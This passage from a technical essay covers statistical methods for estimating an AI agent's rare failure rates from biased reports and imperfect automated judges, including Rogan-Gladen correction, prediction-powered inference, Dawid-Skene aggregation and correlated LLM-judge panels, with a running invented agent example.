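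The repair requires a value for c, which Elkan and Noto estimate by averaging the model's output over the reported cases in held-out data. In their simulation, this gave 0.193 from only 20 reported cases, when the true value was 0.2. But their proof assumes that every reported case was certain to be positive, given its features. That is nearly true when the two classes hardly overlap, but it is badly wrong for the agent, because long tasks have only a 16% chance of failing. The estimator would put c at 2.6%, which would make the corrected failure rate for long tasks 125%.

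No estimator can recover c from the reports alone, as Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018) explain in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*. Twenty reports could come from 20 failures that users always report, 100 that they report 20% of the time, or 400 that they report 5% of the time. Choosing between these explanations requires a further assumption, for example that the agent always fails at some kinds of task, but this may not be true of a competent agent.

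Someone can instead check a random sample of the silent tasks. A hundred silent long tasks contain about 13 unreported failures, enough for a rough estimate of c, but a hundred silent ordinary tasks probably contain none.

### Reporting that differs between regions

*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) calls a constant c the most widely used assumption in this field and also the most restrictive. Bekker and colleagues give the example of medical records, which contain a diagnosis only if the patient went to a doctor. Whether a patient goes depends on how bad the symptoms are and on the patient's social position.

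An agent's users may likewise notice an error in a short answer but miss one in a long piece of work. Suppose they report 80% of the failures on ordinary tasks and 5% of those on long ones. The agent then receives 16 reports about ordinary tasks and four about long ones. That is 20 reports for 100 failures, so the overall c is still 20%. Dividing by it gives the correct overall failure rate of 1%, but the wrong rates for long tasks (4%) and ordinary ones (0.84%). As a result, the agent never asks, even though the tester used the correct average.

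The general formula, which *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) derives, replaces c with a reporting rate e(x) that depends on the task:

learned probability = e(x) × true probability.

Bekker and colleagues correct the distortion by counting each reported failure 1/e(x) times and subtracting the added failures from the count of successes. The four reports on long tasks count 20 times each and give 80 failures, and the other 16 reports count 1.25 times each and give 20, which are the true numbers. This weighting makes the estimate noisier. Chance alone will often produce two or six reports on long tasks instead of four, which moves the estimate to 40 or 120 failures.

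This method needs the reporting rates, and Bekker and colleagues show that an algorithm can learn them from the reports only under further assumptions. One is that reporting depends on fewer features than failure does. In the invented example, both depend on task length, so the tester could not tell from more reports of the same kind whether long tasks are safe or just poorly reported. Guessing the rates is risky, especially guessing too low. If the tester takes the 5% rate for 2.5%, the estimate doubles to 160 failures, while taking it for 10% halves the estimate to 40.

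### Choosing which tasks to check

Checking suspicious tasks more often than others introduces its own bias. Medical researchers call this verification bias, because doctors mostly verify a screening result when it is abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients. A scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, 75 of whom have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and five have cancer. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the true recall is nearer 57%.

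The correction depends heavily on the few cancers found in patients with normal scans. If there had been two instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which 10% had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, and the corrected AUC mostly fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A study of 100 patients who all had the definitive test would have been about as precise.

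The same thing happens if a tester reviews all 500 long tasks, because the failure model flagged them, but only 5% of the rest. The review should find 80 failures among the long tasks and one among the 475 others, so the model's recall appears to be 99%. The correction counts that one failure 20 times, because only one in 20 of the other tasks was reviewed, and gives the true recall of 80%. But the review has a 37% chance of finding no failures among the 475, and the corrected recall is then 100%. If it finds two, the corrected recall is 67%.

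These corrections assume that the checker chose tasks using only information the correction accounts for. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) show what can happen otherwise in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram which patients would need a blocked heart artery reopened or bypassed. Only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test had labels. The models had AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77 among tested patients. Among untested patients, they ranked the risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days worse than chance, with AUCs of 0.38 to 0.48.

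Their explanation is that doctors send a patient with a normal ECG for the test only when something else, such as the symptoms, is alarming. Among tested patients, a normal ECG therefore goes with disease that the ECG cannot show, and a model learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning. The switch from one outcome to another may account for part of the drop. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because models trained only on kinds of heart attack that are visible on an ECG were evaluated on the same outcome among the untested patients and kept AUCs of about 0.7.

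Reviewers of an agent's work could produce this reversal too. Suppose they review every long task, but review an ordinary one only after an angry message from the user. They might then see 40 ordinary tasks, of which 16 failed. In the reviewed data, ordinary tasks fail 40% of the time and long ones 16%, so an agent that learned from these reviews would ask about everything.

### Decisions that hide their own results

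Sometimes a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where if the judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that defendant would have failed to appear. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new decision system then come from the system it is meant to improve on.

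An agent that asks for help creates the same gap in its own records. Once it hands over all long tasks, it gets no more labels on how it would have done alone, just as the careful demonstrators in Catcher provided no labels close to bad fruit. If an update cut its failure rate on long tasks to 2%, it would still lose 500 by asking for help it no longer needed. Retraining on the remaining data can make matters worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example in which a decision-maker sees outcomes only for accepted applicants, all of whom turn out well, so each retraining pushes the model to the most favorable setting allowed. The agent can avoid this by doing a few randomly chosen long tasks alone. At a failure rate of 16%, each of these tasks has an expected loss of 3.2, compared with 1 for asking, so getting the label adds 2.2 to the expected loss.

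### How false alarms swamp rare failures

Now suppose a judge labels every task but makes mistakes. Let θ be the true failure rate, r the judge's recall and f its false alarm rate. The judge flags a share r of the failures and a share f of the successes, so the measured failure rate m is

m = rθ + f(1 − θ).

With a true failure rate of 1%, a recall of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, m is 0.9% + 0.99% = 1.89%. Among 10,000 tasks, the judge correctly flags 90 failures and wrongly flags 99 successes. For an agent that never failed, it would still measure a failure rate of 1%. If the agent in this example halved its failures, the measured rate would fall by only about a quarter.

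For at least half the alarms to be correct, rθ must be at least f(1 − θ), so r/f must be at least (1 − θ)/θ. At a base rate of 1%, that minimum is 99, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) calculates for tools that predict violent crime. The judge above has an r/f of 90, so slightly fewer than half its alarms would be correct at that base rate.

The relative distortion is greatest where failures are rarest. With this judge, the measured failure rate is 15.2% for long tasks, which is close to the true rate, and 1.2% for ordinary tasks, which is more than five times the true rate. The agent would still make the right decisions. But if the false alarm rate were 5%, ordinary tasks would appear to fail 5.2% of the time, and the agent would ask about all of them.

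### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Anyone who knows r and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

θ = (m − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. In the example, it gives (1.89 − 1) / (90 − 1), which is 1%. The denominator, recall minus the false alarm rate, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags failures and successes at the same rate.

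The correction multiplies any error in the measured rate by 1/J, which is 1.1 for the judge above and 5 for a judge with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%. When failures are rare, even a good judge can leave the corrected rate unreliable, because f is nearly as large as m and the tester has to estimate it. Suppose the tester runs the judge on 300 tasks known to be successes and expects three false alarms. The corrected failure rate is 2.1% if there are none and −0.1% if there are six.

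Negative rates occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false alarm rate for one film catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a judge with a false alarm rate of 3.2% and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the measured rate is below 3.2%. This avoids a negative rate, but a reader could mistake the zero for evidence that the thing measured never happens. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their authorized limits, uses a judge that flags too much. It takes a more cautious approach, basing its main results on the uncorrected labels and giving the corrected rate only to show how much the answer could change.

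*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, has a better solution. The cases it looks for occur in about one in a thousand reports, too rarely for the correction to be meaningful, so it applies the correction only within a preselected group in which 78% are true cases. The invented agent's long tasks are such a group. Their corrected rate stays between 15% and 17% whether the tester finds no false alarms or six.

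If the judge raises no alarms, m is zero and the formula gives −f / (r − f), which is zero or less whatever the true failure rate. A known recall would still put an upper limit on that rate. With a recall of 20%, no alarms in 100 tasks is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 15%. If the recall might be zero, the lack of alarms doesn't limit the failure rate.

### Using the judge only as far as it helps

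A different approach is to measure the judge's average error directly. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), people check a random sample of tasks that the judge has also labeled. The estimate is the judge's failure rate on the remaining tasks, minus the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate in the sample. If the judge flags 1.9% of the sample and people find 1% failures, the correction is −0.9 points. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and gives the judge's labels a weight:

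θ = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate elsewhere − judge's rate in sample).

The tester chooses λ to minimize the variance, so a poor judge gets a weight near zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved that in large samples plain PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that is better than chance. PPI++ does at least as well as plain PPI. They tested the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, with two OpenAI models as judges and human labels for 10% of the data. The 90% confidence intervals for the win rate were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is almost useless for a number between 0 and 1.

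Those win rates were near 50%, and the simulations in the same paper stop at a true rate of 10%. The table applies the paper's variance formulas to the invented agent, with people checking 1,000 random tasks and the judge from the example labeling the other 9,000.

| Method | Standard error around a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.40 points |
| Plain PPI | 0.36 points |
| Human labels alone | 0.31 points |
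| PPI++ | 0.25 points |

Two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the judge, even though the judge catches 90% of failures. The third, PPI++, gives the judge a weight of 0.43 and gains a little precision. The formulas assume a large sample, and this one has only ten expected failures, so the true errors may be larger.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, try to make estimates from few human labels more precise. They use maximum likelihood estimation to find the failure rate and the judge's recall and false alarm rate that together best explain all the labels. Without restrictions, this is as precise as PPI++ in large samples. They then constrain the recall and false alarm rate to ranges estimated from the human-labeled cases, to rule out implausible values. On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this lowered the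 mean squared error by up to about 9%. Grouping the cases by the judge's confidence, with separate error rates for each group, lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest reductions when labels were scarce.

If the ranges exclude the true values, the constraint causes a bias that more data will not remove. At a failure rate of 1%, the formulas of Shen and colleagues imply that an error in the assumed false alarm rate does 99 times as much damage as an equal error in the assumed recall. A tester with a limited budget should therefore measure the false alarm rate first, which is also easier because successes are plentiful.

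### One judge, two sets of error rates

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, so measuring them once and reusing them can bias a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared error rates when comparing two small language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points, and its interval also excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

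A judge's recall can differ between kinds of task, as it can between models. Suppose the tester measures 90% recall on ordinary tasks, but the judge catches only a quarter of the failures on long ones. Correcting with the 90% figure then gives an estimated failure rate of 4.3% for long tasks, and the agent stops asking about them.

Low recall is a realistic worry. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 language-model judges checked the same outputs, and all 14 missed 26% of the invalid ones, so adding judges alone does not solve the problem.

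### An ordering agent whose gate never failed it

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a deployed system with almost no recall. Their company, Lumivate, makes an agent that takes food and drink orders by chat, and they tested it for a Singapore coffee brand in simulated conversations. An automatic gate decided whether each conversation passed. In one batch of 100 conversations it flagged none, while human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the transcripts. Typical defects were adding items the customer had not ordered and mishandling the step where the customer confirms the order.

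A language model also judged every round, giving a pass or fail on three qualities (understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice, and personalization). It could also add a note about a suspected bug. In a set of 220 rounds, it wrote notes on 125, and 114 of these described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart. The judge had no category for such problems, and 113 of the 114 ended up under "brand voice".

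Better categories alone would not have changed the result, because the gate did not use the judge's scores. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. It passed all 144 rounds in that set where the agent responded and the judge noted a quality problem.

The zero therefore reflects how the gate was set up and is weak evidence of how well a language model can detect defects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, although they also present the gate's result as the judge's recall. They recommend adding the missing categories and letting them fail a round. The gate would then act on the judge's notes, but nobody has measured how many of the notes are correct. The judge wrote notes on 57% of rounds. In a separate blind check of 80 rounds, one person found defects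 in 15 rounds and another in 9. Together they found defects in 16 rounds, or 20%. If the two sets of rounds are similar, a gate that acted on every note would raise many false alarms. The two people also made mistakes, since most of their disagreements were over real defects that one of them had missed.

The evidence comes from one product, studied by its maker, using conversations chosen to overrepresent difficult orders. A single analyst reviewed the batch with 23 defects, for which the 95% interval for the gate's recall is 0% to 14%. In an earlier batch, the gate caught two of nine recurring problems (22%, with an interval of 6% to 55%). Zhang and colleagues use the Rogan-Gladen formula to suggest a true failure rate of 29% to 56% when a gate reports failures in 10% of rounds. They call this only an illustration, because they assumed the false alarm rate and measured recall per recurring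 problem, while the formula needs recall per round.

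## Combining several unreliable labels

A tester who cannot rely on one judge can ask several about the same task and combine their answers. The simplest way is a majority vote. Another is to estimate each judge's error rates and use them to turn the votes into a probability that the task failed. Either way, the gain depends on how well the judges recognize failures and how often they make the same mistakes.

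### Majority vote

Suppose three judges review all 10,000 tasks of the invented agent. Each has a recall of 80% and a false alarm rate of 2%, and their errors are independent. One judge alone catches 80 of the 100 failures and raises 198 false alarms. A majority vote, which counts a task as a failure if at least two judges flag it, catches about 90 failures and raises about 12 false alarms.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, proved a condition under which the vote recovers every class. For a given class, let g be the share of judges who are right with a probability above 1/2 + δ, and let the remaining share b be right with a probability of at least U. If the judges err independently, the vote's error rate falls to zero as the panel grows, provided that for every class

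g × (1/2 + δ) + b × U > 1/2.

In other words, the judges' average accuracy on each class must be above one half. For failures, that accuracy is the recall. The condition holds if 60% of the judges catch more than 90% of failures and the rest catch at least 10%. It may not hold if only half the judges are that good. The condition does not depend on the base rate, so a large panel can recover even a very rare class if its members can recognize it.

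When average recall is below one half, adding judges makes the majority vote worse. If nine judges each have a recall of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2%, a majority of them catches only 27% of failures, fewer than one judge would catch alone. Their votes are still informative, because three judges seldom raise a false alarm about the same task. A rule that required flags from at least three of the nine would catch 77% of failures and raise about six false alarms among the 9,900 successes. The tester has to know the judges' error rates to find such a rule.

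Agreement between the judges is a poor substitute for those rates. Testers often report Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two judges achieve. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that accurate judges can have a low kappa when one class dominates. Two of the three judges in the example agree on 95.8% of tasks, but two judges who labeled at random, using "fine" as often as these two do, would agree on 94.6%. Their kappa is therefore only 0.22, which many testers would take as a sign of bad judges.

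### The Dawid-Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates when nobody knows the true answers. Their problem was compiling patient records that contained errors. The model has a base rate π and, for each judge, a confusion matrix, which gives the probability of each label for each true class. For the judges in the example, the matrix is:

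| | Label "fine" | Label "failure" |
|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 98% | 2% |
| Task failed | 20% | 80% |

Each row sums to 100%, so with two classes the matrix has only two independent entries, the false alarm rate f and the recall r.

To work out which tasks failed, the tester needs the judges' error rates, but counting their errors requires knowing the true outcomes. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two calculations. Let q be the current probability that a task failed. A common first guess for q is the share of judges who flagged the task.

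The M-step updates the rates, counting each task as a fraction q of a failure and a fraction 1 − q of a success:

- π = the average of q over all tasks
- r = the sum of q over the tasks this judge flagged, divided by the sum of q over all tasks
- f = the sum of 1 − q over the tasks this judge flagged, divided by the sum of 1 − q over all tasks

The E-step then uses these rates to update q for each task by Bayes' rule. The odds of failure start at π/(1 − π). Each flag multiplies them by r/f, and each "fine" label multiplies them by (1 − r)/(1 − f). The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

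In the example, the starting odds are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies them by 40, and a "fine" label divides them by about 5.

| Flags out of three | Expected number of tasks | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,319 | 0.009% |
| 1 | 580 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 50 | 77% |
| 3 | 51 | 99.8% |

A majority vote would treat the last two rows alike. The model's result can also differ from the majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two of three judges choose a category with a base rate of 20%, but its probability is only 11% because the third judge is much more accurate. If a judge's labels are unrelated to the truth, r equals f and the labels don't change the odds.

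The standard model has one base rate for all tasks, which is a problem when failures cluster. After a single flag, a long task has a 24% chance of failure and an ordinary one has a 0.35% chance, but the model gives 1.7% for both. Its probabilities add up to the correct total of 100 failures, but they assign 65 to long tasks and 35 to the others, when the true numbers are 80 and 20. The agent would still ask about long tasks, whose estimated failure rate is 13%, but it would wrongly go ahead alone on a kind of task where the true rate is 5.5% and the estimate is 4.6%. Estimating a separate base rate for each kind of task removes this error.

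### Feedback without false alarms

With f constrained to zero, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues did for feedback without mismatch noise, one "failure" label settles that a state is a blind spot. After n "fine" labels and no "failure", the probability of a blind spot is

π(1 − r)ⁿ / (π(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − π),

where r is now the chance that one visit to a blind spot produces a "failure" label. The next table starts from a probability of 10%. The middle column matches the earlier example of the car and the ambulances.

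| "Fine" labels in a row | r = 50% | r = 5% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 6.2% | 9.1% |
| 50 | below 0.01% | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 100 | below 0.01% | 0.07% | 3.9% |

Where failures are rare within a blind spot, even 100 "fine" labels are weak evidence of safety. The algorithm makes this problem worse by estimating a single failure rate, r, for all blind spots. If most blind spots fail half the time, the estimate will be near 50%, and five "fine" labels will lower any state's probability of being a blind spot to 0.3%. For a blind spot that fails on 1% of visits, the correct probability after five "fine" labels is 9.6%.

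The constraint also makes mistakes permanent. If a judge wrongly objected to 1% of acceptable actions, 63% of the safe states with 100 labels would receive at least one "failure" label. The model would then classify those states as blind spots with certainty.

### Too few failures to measure recall

The M-step estimates recall from the failures alone. Even if every true outcome were known, 100 failures in 10,000 tasks would give a standard error of 4 percentage points for a recall of 80%. With 10 failures in 1,000 tasks, it would be 13 points, while the standard error of the false alarm rate would be only 0.4 points. The actual standard errors are larger because the algorithm must infer which tasks failed. Passonneau and Carpenter add a small fractional count to each cell of the matrix, which stops a handful of cases from producing an estimated error rate of exactly zero.

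Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces the number of quantities to estimate when judges give ratings on a scale. The method assigns each item a hidden quality θ and models a judge's ratings as

P(rating ≥ k) = σ(αθ − βₖ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The number α is how steeply the judge's ratings rise with quality, and the thresholds βₖ record how lenient the judge is. The fitting procedure shrinks α toward zero for uninformative judges. On a five-point scale, each judge needs five numbers, whereas a confusion matrix has 25 cells.

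Ahn compared two methods of combining five language-model judges' assessments of news summaries, AGORA and Dawid-Skene, and scored each by its rank correlation with human ratings. With all 1,600 summaries, AGORA scored 0.556 and Dawid-Skene 0.555. With samples of 50 summaries, AGORA scored 0.550 and Dawid-Skene 0.529. AGORA also beat Dawid-Skene on samples of 50 in nearly all of 60 other randomly chosen panels of five judges.

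With only "fine" and "failure" as labels, though, AGORA needs two numbers per judge, so it no longer needs fewer than Dawid-Skene. A tester could regain this advantage by asking judges how serious a problem is instead of whether there is one. Nobody has yet shown that this helps with rare failures, since Ahn's benchmarks measure how well the scores rank ordinary summaries, dialogue replies and translations.

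### Dependence on starting values

EM improves its guess at each step, but it may stop at a solution that is only locally best. Swapping the two classes also always produces a wrong solution, in which the base rate becomes 99% and every confusion matrix changes to match. This solution fits the labels exactly as well as the correct one, so only the starting guess can lead EM to the correct one.

The starting point also affects how long the algorithm takes. In the three-judge example, starting from the share of judges who flagged each case gives a first base rate estimate of 2.8%, because every lone false alarm counts as a third of a failure. Another round lowers the estimate only to 2.5%. Starting from the majority vote gives a first estimate of 1.01%, with a recall of 84% and a false alarm rate of 1.95%, all close to the true values. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm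 and its Variants* (2016) calls majority vote the more natural and commonly used starting point.

But starting EM from a majority vote can fail completely when failures are rare. If no task in a small sample gets two flags, the initial estimate of the failure rate is zero, and EM can never raise it. In *Spectral Methods meet EM*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) avoid the vote by first estimating the judges' error rates from how their labels coincide, then refining those estimates with EM. They prove that the result is close to the best achievable accuracy under the Dawid-Skene model, which assumes that the judges' errors are independent.

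### Judges who recognize only the common class

Some judges recognize successes reliably but are poor at spotting failures. Dawid-Skene can represent such judges because it estimates each judge's recall and false alarm rate separately. GLAD, a popular model from 2009, gives each judge one ability and each item one difficulty, so it has to treat a judge as equally accurate on both classes, as Singer and colleagues note.

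The judges in the example are right about 98% of all tasks, mostly because successes are common. A model that used 98% as the judges' accuracy on both successes and failures would treat a "fine" label as ten times stronger evidence than it is. Two flags and one "fine" would then give a 33% chance of failure instead of 77%, and the model would label the task a success.

Singer and colleagues proposed a model called CC-Rasch, which has a separate ability and difficulty for each class. The probability that judge j is right about item i of true class k is

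σ(ability of j on class k − difficulty of i within class k).

They compared it with older methods on 16 binary and 11 multiclass crowd-labeled datasets. One of these methods was PLAT, a 2015 method for imbalanced labels that adjusts the share of positive votes needed to label an item positive, instead of fixing it at half. The table gives average recall of the rarest class on the datasets where the most common class was at least three times as large.

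| Method | Three multiclass sets | Eight binary sets |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.185 | 0.732 |
| GLAD | 0.185 | 0.776 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.296 | 0.803 |
| PLAT | – | 0.881 |
| CC-Rasch | 0.370 | 0.888 |

The multiclass result rests on very little data. CC-Rasch beat Dawid-Skene on only one of the three sets, with a recall of 0.667 against 0.444, and tied on the other two. All these recalls are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the rarest class had nine items and that CC-Rasch correctly labeled only two more of them than Dawid-Skene did.

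The binary sets give firmer evidence that CC-Rasch has higher recall, but it also raised more false alarms. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was lower than Dawid-Skene's on all eight sets. On a set of product comparisons, switching from Dawid-Skene to CC-Rasch raised recall from 0.640 to 0.825 but lowered macro F1 from 0.843 to 0.707. About one item in eight belonged to the rare class, so these scores imply that the false alarm rate rose from about 2% to about 18%. At 18%, the invented agent would get nearly 1,800 false alarms and about 80 correct ones.

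Singer and colleagues fitted Dawid-Skene using judge error rates estimated from true labels, but on the most imbalanced sets it still found fewer rare cases than CC-Rasch. They take this as a sign that the difficulty of the cases matters as well as the judges' ability. However, the comparison measured only recall, which any method can raise by flagging more cases. The benchmark did not measure whether the probabilities were calibrated.

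### Judges who make the same mistakes

All the methods so far assume that the judges' errors are independent given the true class. If the second and third judges copy the first, three flags provide no more evidence than one. The probability of failure is then 29%, but a model that assumes independence would put it at 99.8%.

Partial copying is also harmful. If the three judges copy one another on a random 10% of tasks and vote independently on the rest, a task flagged by all three has a 73% chance of being a failure. The copying raises the chance that all three wrongly flag a success about 250-fold, from 8 in a million to 2,000 in a million. When failures are rare, these shared false alarms make up a large part of the unanimous flags.

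A standard measure of the loss is the effective number of votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With 10% copying, φ is 0.1 within each class, so three judges count as 2.5 votes. That modest loss gives little warning of the 250-fold increase in unanimous false alarms, because the formula describes the variance of an average and not the chance of a rare coincidence.

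*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation for nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items with 100 human answers each. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above about 2.6.

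The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. A simulated panel with the same error rates but independent errors was right on 94.0%. Some items were hard for all the models, but this explained only 7% of the gap between the two panels. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

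Better aggregation barely helped. Dawid-Skene scored 70.7%, below the majority vote. Weighting judges by their true accuracy, which a tester would not normally know, gave 72.2%. Across four datasets, the best stable method closed 11% of the gap. A third method, which used the correlations to choose weights, closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than majority vote on another.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that stronger judges can be more alike. Ten judges built from five small open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, and each chose the better answer in 91–93% of pairs. Together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. Adding five open models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's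 majority was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models.

Ignoring the correlation can also make a comparison look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly compared two sets of answers on 100 pairs, first counting every vote as a separate observation and then counting each pair once. On one group of questions, the first method found a significant difference that the second did not in 28% of the comparisons.

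### Modeling the dependence

Kohli concludes that if a panel of judges is worth about two independent votes, no weighting can raise that to three. This holds for the variance of an average, but the pattern of agreement among judges can also be informative. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) construct a case where each judge flags half of the successes and half of the failures, so a single vote is uninformative. The panel splits about evenly on successes, while on failures most judges vote the same way, whether to flag or not to flag. A rule based on how lopsided the vote is makes almost no errors once the panel is large, whereas a rule that assumes independence can't extract any information from these votes.

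Their method borrows the Ising model from physics. Let v be 1 for a judge who flags the task and 0 otherwise. For each true class, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(sum over judges of hⱼvⱼ + sum over pairs of wⱼₖvⱼvₖ).

Here hⱼ is judge j's own tendency to flag, and wⱼₖ is the extra tendency of judges j and k to flag together. If the w's are the same for both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence. If they differ, the best rule also includes terms for pairs of flags, so a second flag can add less when it comes from a judge that tends to flag together with the first than when it comes from an unrelated judge.

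*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for hidden causes that sway several judges at once, such as answer length. The method separates the shared variation in the scores into a few hidden factors and treats one as true quality. The simpler of its two versions picks the strongest factor, which is risky when failures are rare. In the three-judge example, if the judges copied one another on a third of the successes, their shared false alarms would produce more common variation than the real failures. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the strongest factor may not be quality.

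The table gives the accuracy of the fuller version of each method. The model that treats judges as independent is Dawid-Skene for CARE and a similar weighted vote for the Ising model.

| Test | Class balance | Majority vote | Independent-judge model | Dependence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising: relevant passages | Not stated | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Ising: toxic comments | Sampled to be roughly even | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
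| Ising: correct summaries | About even | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| CARE: better of two answers | No rare class | 0.701 | 0.551 | 0.779 |
| CARE: safer of two answers | No rare class | 0.698 | 0.548 | 0.731 |
| CARE: better of two summaries | No rare class | 0.600 | 0.705 | 0.814 |
| CARE: toxic comments | Not stated | 0.691 | 0.735 | 0.749 |

These gains are larger than any that Kohli found, and they show that Dawid-Skene can do much worse than a plain vote when its assumption fails. Kohli argues that CARE faces the same limit as other methods but did not test it. The judges and tasks also differed, so the results do not directly contradict each other. CARE's headline figure is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with majority vote on one set of ratings. On the same set, the reduction was 9% compared with a simple average of the scores.

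None of these gains was measured on data where failures are rare. When judges choose between two answers, neither position is naturally rare, and the same is true of the pairs Hossain and colleagues used. In Kohli's main dataset, "contradiction" made up 16.5% of the true labels. Singer and colleagues did look for imbalance, but even in their most uneven set, one case in 20 belonged to the rare class.

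Rare failures are likely to be a bigger problem for the dependence models, because those models have more to estimate. With six judges, the full Ising model needs 21 numbers for the failures alone, while Dawid-Skene needs six. Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted the Ising model to about 1,000 summaries, roughly half of them incorrect. At a base rate of 1%, collecting 500 failures would take about 50,000 tasks. For CARE's more elaborate version, Zhao and colleagues proved a bound on how many items are enough for accurate estimates. The bound grows with the inverse square of the smallest group's share, so it is a hundred times larger when that group is one tenth as common.

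Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to choose the voting rule. They found that the best rule depends on whether most judges share their errors or only a few do. When they applied this procedure to eight sets of factual claims, it selected plain majority voting every time.

Because failures are rare, a random trusted set would be mostly successes, so the invented agent's tester should begin with the flagged tasks. If a person checks ten tasks chosen at random from those with three flags and all ten are failures, even 10% copying is unlikely, because it would produce that result only 4% of the time. Shared misses are harder to detect. Independent judges would leave about one failure among the 9,300 tasks that nobody flagged, and judges who always copied one another would leave 20. Even with 20, a person would have to check nearly 500 unflagged tasks to find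 one.

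## Training a failure model on imbalanced data

Once a tester has settled which tasks failed, they can train a failure model to predict failure on new tasks. When failures are rare in the training data, the classifier often predicts success for every task. Many testers respond by rebalancing the data until failures are as common as successes. The classifier then predicts some failures, but the failure probabilities it gives are usually far too high for an agent that has to decide when to ask.

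### Why a classifier always answers "fine"

Most classifiers predict a failure only when its estimated probability is above 50%. The length model never gives a probability above 16%, so this cut-off labels all 10,000 tasks "fine", even though the probabilities are exactly right. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) found that in simulations where 1% of cases were events, logistic regression with a 50% cut-off typically caught none of them. A model with accurate probabilities needs only a lower cut-off, which is 5% for the invented agent.

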